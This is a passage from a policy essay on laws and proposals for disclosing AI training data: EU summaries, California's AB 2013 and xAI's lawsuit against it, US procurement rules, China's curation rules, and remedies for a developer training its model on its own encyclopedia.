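These grades fit an older pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a Stanford-led annual scorecard, reports that the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that they had also scored poorly on data in both earlier editions. The average may have fallen partly because the index added new indicators and assessed several companies, including xAI, for the first time. xAI's score predates its European summaries.

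The EU has started to enforce the duty. Its AI Office gained the power to do so on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some recipients had published no summary (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

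Enforcement may get the websites listed, which would be progress. But the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and some about security, and neither subject has much to do with slant. The Commission has also ruled out checking whether a developer trained on any specific content.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system that they have released since 2022 and offer to Californians (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists 12 required items, including the sources and owners of the data and the number of data points.

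Some of these items suit an encyclopedia better than the European ones. The law has no 3% threshold, so a developer that lists its sources properly would have to include its own encyclopedia, however small. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified a dataset, and for what purpose. Having a model rewrite Wikipedia would clearly count as a modification, although the developer might be allowed to give its purpose as "to improve accuracy".

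The law is weaker in practice because it requires only a "high-level summary". According to Conventus Law, the statute does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. A developer might satisfy it by writing "publicly available reference works". The developer would not have to disclose how heavily it weighted those works in training either, and the number of articles in a dataset does not show how many times the model was trained on them or how much other text was used.

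xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI contends that forcing it to disclose them takes its property without compensation and compels it to speak. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the law modest on its face but thinks the case matters because other companies could use the same arguments against other disclosure laws.

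A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling did not decide the case itself, so xAI can still bring better evidence. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

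*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a policy group that follows the case, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to do so.

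### Federal contracts and state safety laws

The US government regulates political slant only in the AI systems it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). In December, the White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their contract rules and create a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. By May, the Department of Energy (2026) was telling its contracting staff to include the principles in all new solicitations for language models.

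The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance concerns what a model writes, and a vendor could comply without naming any source. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias. CDO Magazine's *OMB Issues New Guidance to Enforce “Unbiased” AI Across Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that agencies should not ask for sensitive technical data such as model weights. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

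Training a model on its owner's encyclopedia could even improve its score on a bias test. The Qwen models that Elbouanani and colleagues trained on Grokipedia treated left-wing and right-wing users' arguments almost equally, unlike the original models. A vendor that ran only that test would report an improvement, and the agency would not learn how the vendor had achieved it or what else had changed.

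The newer state safety laws don't cover training content either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for avoiding catastrophic harm and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, have similar aims, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of them requires a developer to report which reference works it used. An auditor might examine the training data if a company's safety plan promised to screen it for hidden manipulation, but would be looking for much more extreme dangers than a flattering biography.

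### Required curation in China

China requires developers to select their training text. Under rules from August 2023, they must use lawful sources and make their data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A technical document from February 2024 sets out how to apply these rules. Developers sample each source before collecting it and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, which includes material that undermines national unity or "core socialist values". A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

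State bodies also supply approved text. An industry association under the country's internet regulator released a vetted corpus in late 2023, reportedly of about 50 billion tokens, and the *People's Daily* website has built another to represent "mainstream values". One pass over 50 billion tokens would make up about 0.3% of a 15-trillion-token run, slightly more than the English Wikipedia's share in the first phase of Soofi S. Developers do not have to use these corpora, but already vetted text is a safe choice for a company that must pass a security assessment.

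A regulator could learn through that assessment that a developer had replaced Wikipedia, and would probably approve. The public register lists the services that have passed but not their training data. Under the Chinese rules, officials therefore learn a great deal about training data while the public learns very little. The rules also show how easily a duty to use truthful and objective text can become a political test when officials decide what is true.

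### Publishing weights

The most direct remedy would be to make developers publish the weight of each source, as NVIDIA and the team behind Soofi S already do. For an encyclopedia, the figure would need to include text that models have generated from the articles:

$$\text{full weight} = \frac{\text{tokens from the encyclopedia} + \text{tokens derived from it}}{\text{total training tokens}}$$

All three amounts include repeats. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, including two passes over its 20-billion-token encyclopedia and one pass over 300 billion tokens of dialogues, news stories and exercises derived from it. The encyclopedia's own weight is about 0.27%, but its full weight is about 2.3%. A rule that covered only the articles would miss nearly nine-tenths of this text. The full weight would be an estimate, because it would be difficult to decide what counts as derived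 where a model had combined several sources.

Trade secrecy is a better objection to publishing each source's share of the training mixture than to publishing the sources' names. Anyone can find Wikipedia, but finding a good mixture takes expensive experiments, such as training the many small models that the Allen Institute used for *Olmo 3*. NVIDIA's openness is an imperfect precedent because the company sells chips and benefits when others build models. However, a competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that encyclopedias made up 0.3% of a model's training text rather than 0.2%. A rule could cover only reference works and owner-written text, let developers report those shares as ranges, and keep the rest of the recipe private.

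Disclosure also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The European grades suggest that the burden is manageable, since small open developers such as Pleias and OpenLLM France have the best summaries. But these teams chose to be open and often work with public datasets, so they may find the task easier than a small company that has bought data from a broker. The EU lets smaller companies list fewer domains, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to describe only the text it added.

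Published figures might still change nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, argues that data transparency policies often fall short of their aims because they largely ignore research on which disclosures work. Few people choosing a chatbot would look up the mixture weight of its encyclopedia. Journalists, researchers and business customers are more likely to use the figure, and it would greatly help an auditor choose which tests to run.

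### Labels and public logs

A developer could also label text that it or its model wrote, both on the web page and in the files that other companies download. The labels would mainly help other developers decide whether to train on the text. Voluntary labels are unreliable. Batzdorfer and Tölkes found that, within two months, the notices crediting Wikipedia had disappeared from Grokipedia's articles on cities. Labels also disappear when another website copies the text, so a filter would catch the original more reliably than the copies.

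A compulsory label raises the compelled-speech objection that xAI has made against AB 2013. American courts generally give the government more room to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product than statements of opinion. A law requiring the label "This article may be politically biased", which is a judgement, would therefore be much harder to defend than one requiring "Grok wrote this article", a fact that the company itself advertises. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises the free-speech group's brief in the appeal, counters that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The Ninth Circuit's ruling should show how much of this reasoning the courts accept.

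A public log with every version of every article would let readers trace later changes. It would have shown the apparent rewrite of March 2026 directly. Suitable software already exists, since Ruwiki keeps such histories with the same program as Wikipedia. An owner might reasonably object that old versions would preserve libels and private details. Wikipedia handles this by hiding particular versions while keeping a record that they existed.

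Logs cover only the published encyclopedia, which is a more serious limitation. The company could train on a different, private version, and even a published hash would not prove which version it had used.

### Auditors with confidential access

Letting an inspector see the training records would avoid most of the trade-secret problem, because the company would show its data mixture only to a few people bound to confidentiality. In the EU, the AI Office already has much of the necessary power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can require developers to hand over technical documentation, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that it can obtain access to models for evaluation. According to the firm, the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". In one of these, it could ask SpaceXAI whether Grok was trained on Grokipedia,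 and how many times.

The American and Chinese rules give good reason to worry about giving this role to officials. Trump's order has the government decide which models are neutral enough to buy, and China's standard has developers reject sources that conflict with the party's values. A future European or American government could use access to training data to press for more favourable coverage of itself.

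Auditors could be limited to reporting checkable facts, such as which encyclopedias a developer used, who wrote them, how many tokens they and their derivatives contributed, and whether the training copy matched the published one. Readers and researchers could then debate whether the text was fair. Some risk of bias would remain, because somebody has to choose and pay the auditors, and an auditor that depends on the developer for its fees has reason to be lenient.

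### More than one encyclopedia

Disclosure alone would leave an owner free to train on whatever it liked. Developers could reduce their dependence on any single owner by training on several independent reference works and limiting the weight of each. Hodel and West found that a group of models retained more accuracy when they did not all learn from the same text, which gives some support to the general idea, though they did not test encyclopedias against each other.

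Training a model on several encyclopedias would add variety only if they were independent of one another. Much of Grokipedia began as a copy of Wikipedia, so using both adds less variety than it seems to. Someone must also decide which works to include. Giving equal weight to a careful encyclopedia and a careless one would make the model less accurate for the sake of appearing balanced, and a government list of approved encyclopedias would resemble the Chinese system. Developers could instead choose for themselves and publish their choices. Adding a second encyclopedia would cost a small developer little if it was free to download, but commercial reference works may be too expensive.

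Companies and public bodies could also support community-edited works by paying for the heavy traffic from their crawlers, funding tools that detect machine-written submissions, or linking to articles prominently enough to bring in new editors. In the toy model of lock-in, this support maintains the supply of independent text and speeds up the correction of errors.

Critics such as Musk would object that donations to Wikipedia subsidise its slant, and a large donor might expect favourable treatment. Donors could fund servers and software and leave the articles to volunteers, and the public edit history would help outsiders spot interference. They could support other openly edited encyclopedias on the same terms, including ones that Wikipedia's critics start. SpaceXAI could still train Grok on Grokipedia, but other developers would have a well-maintained alternative.
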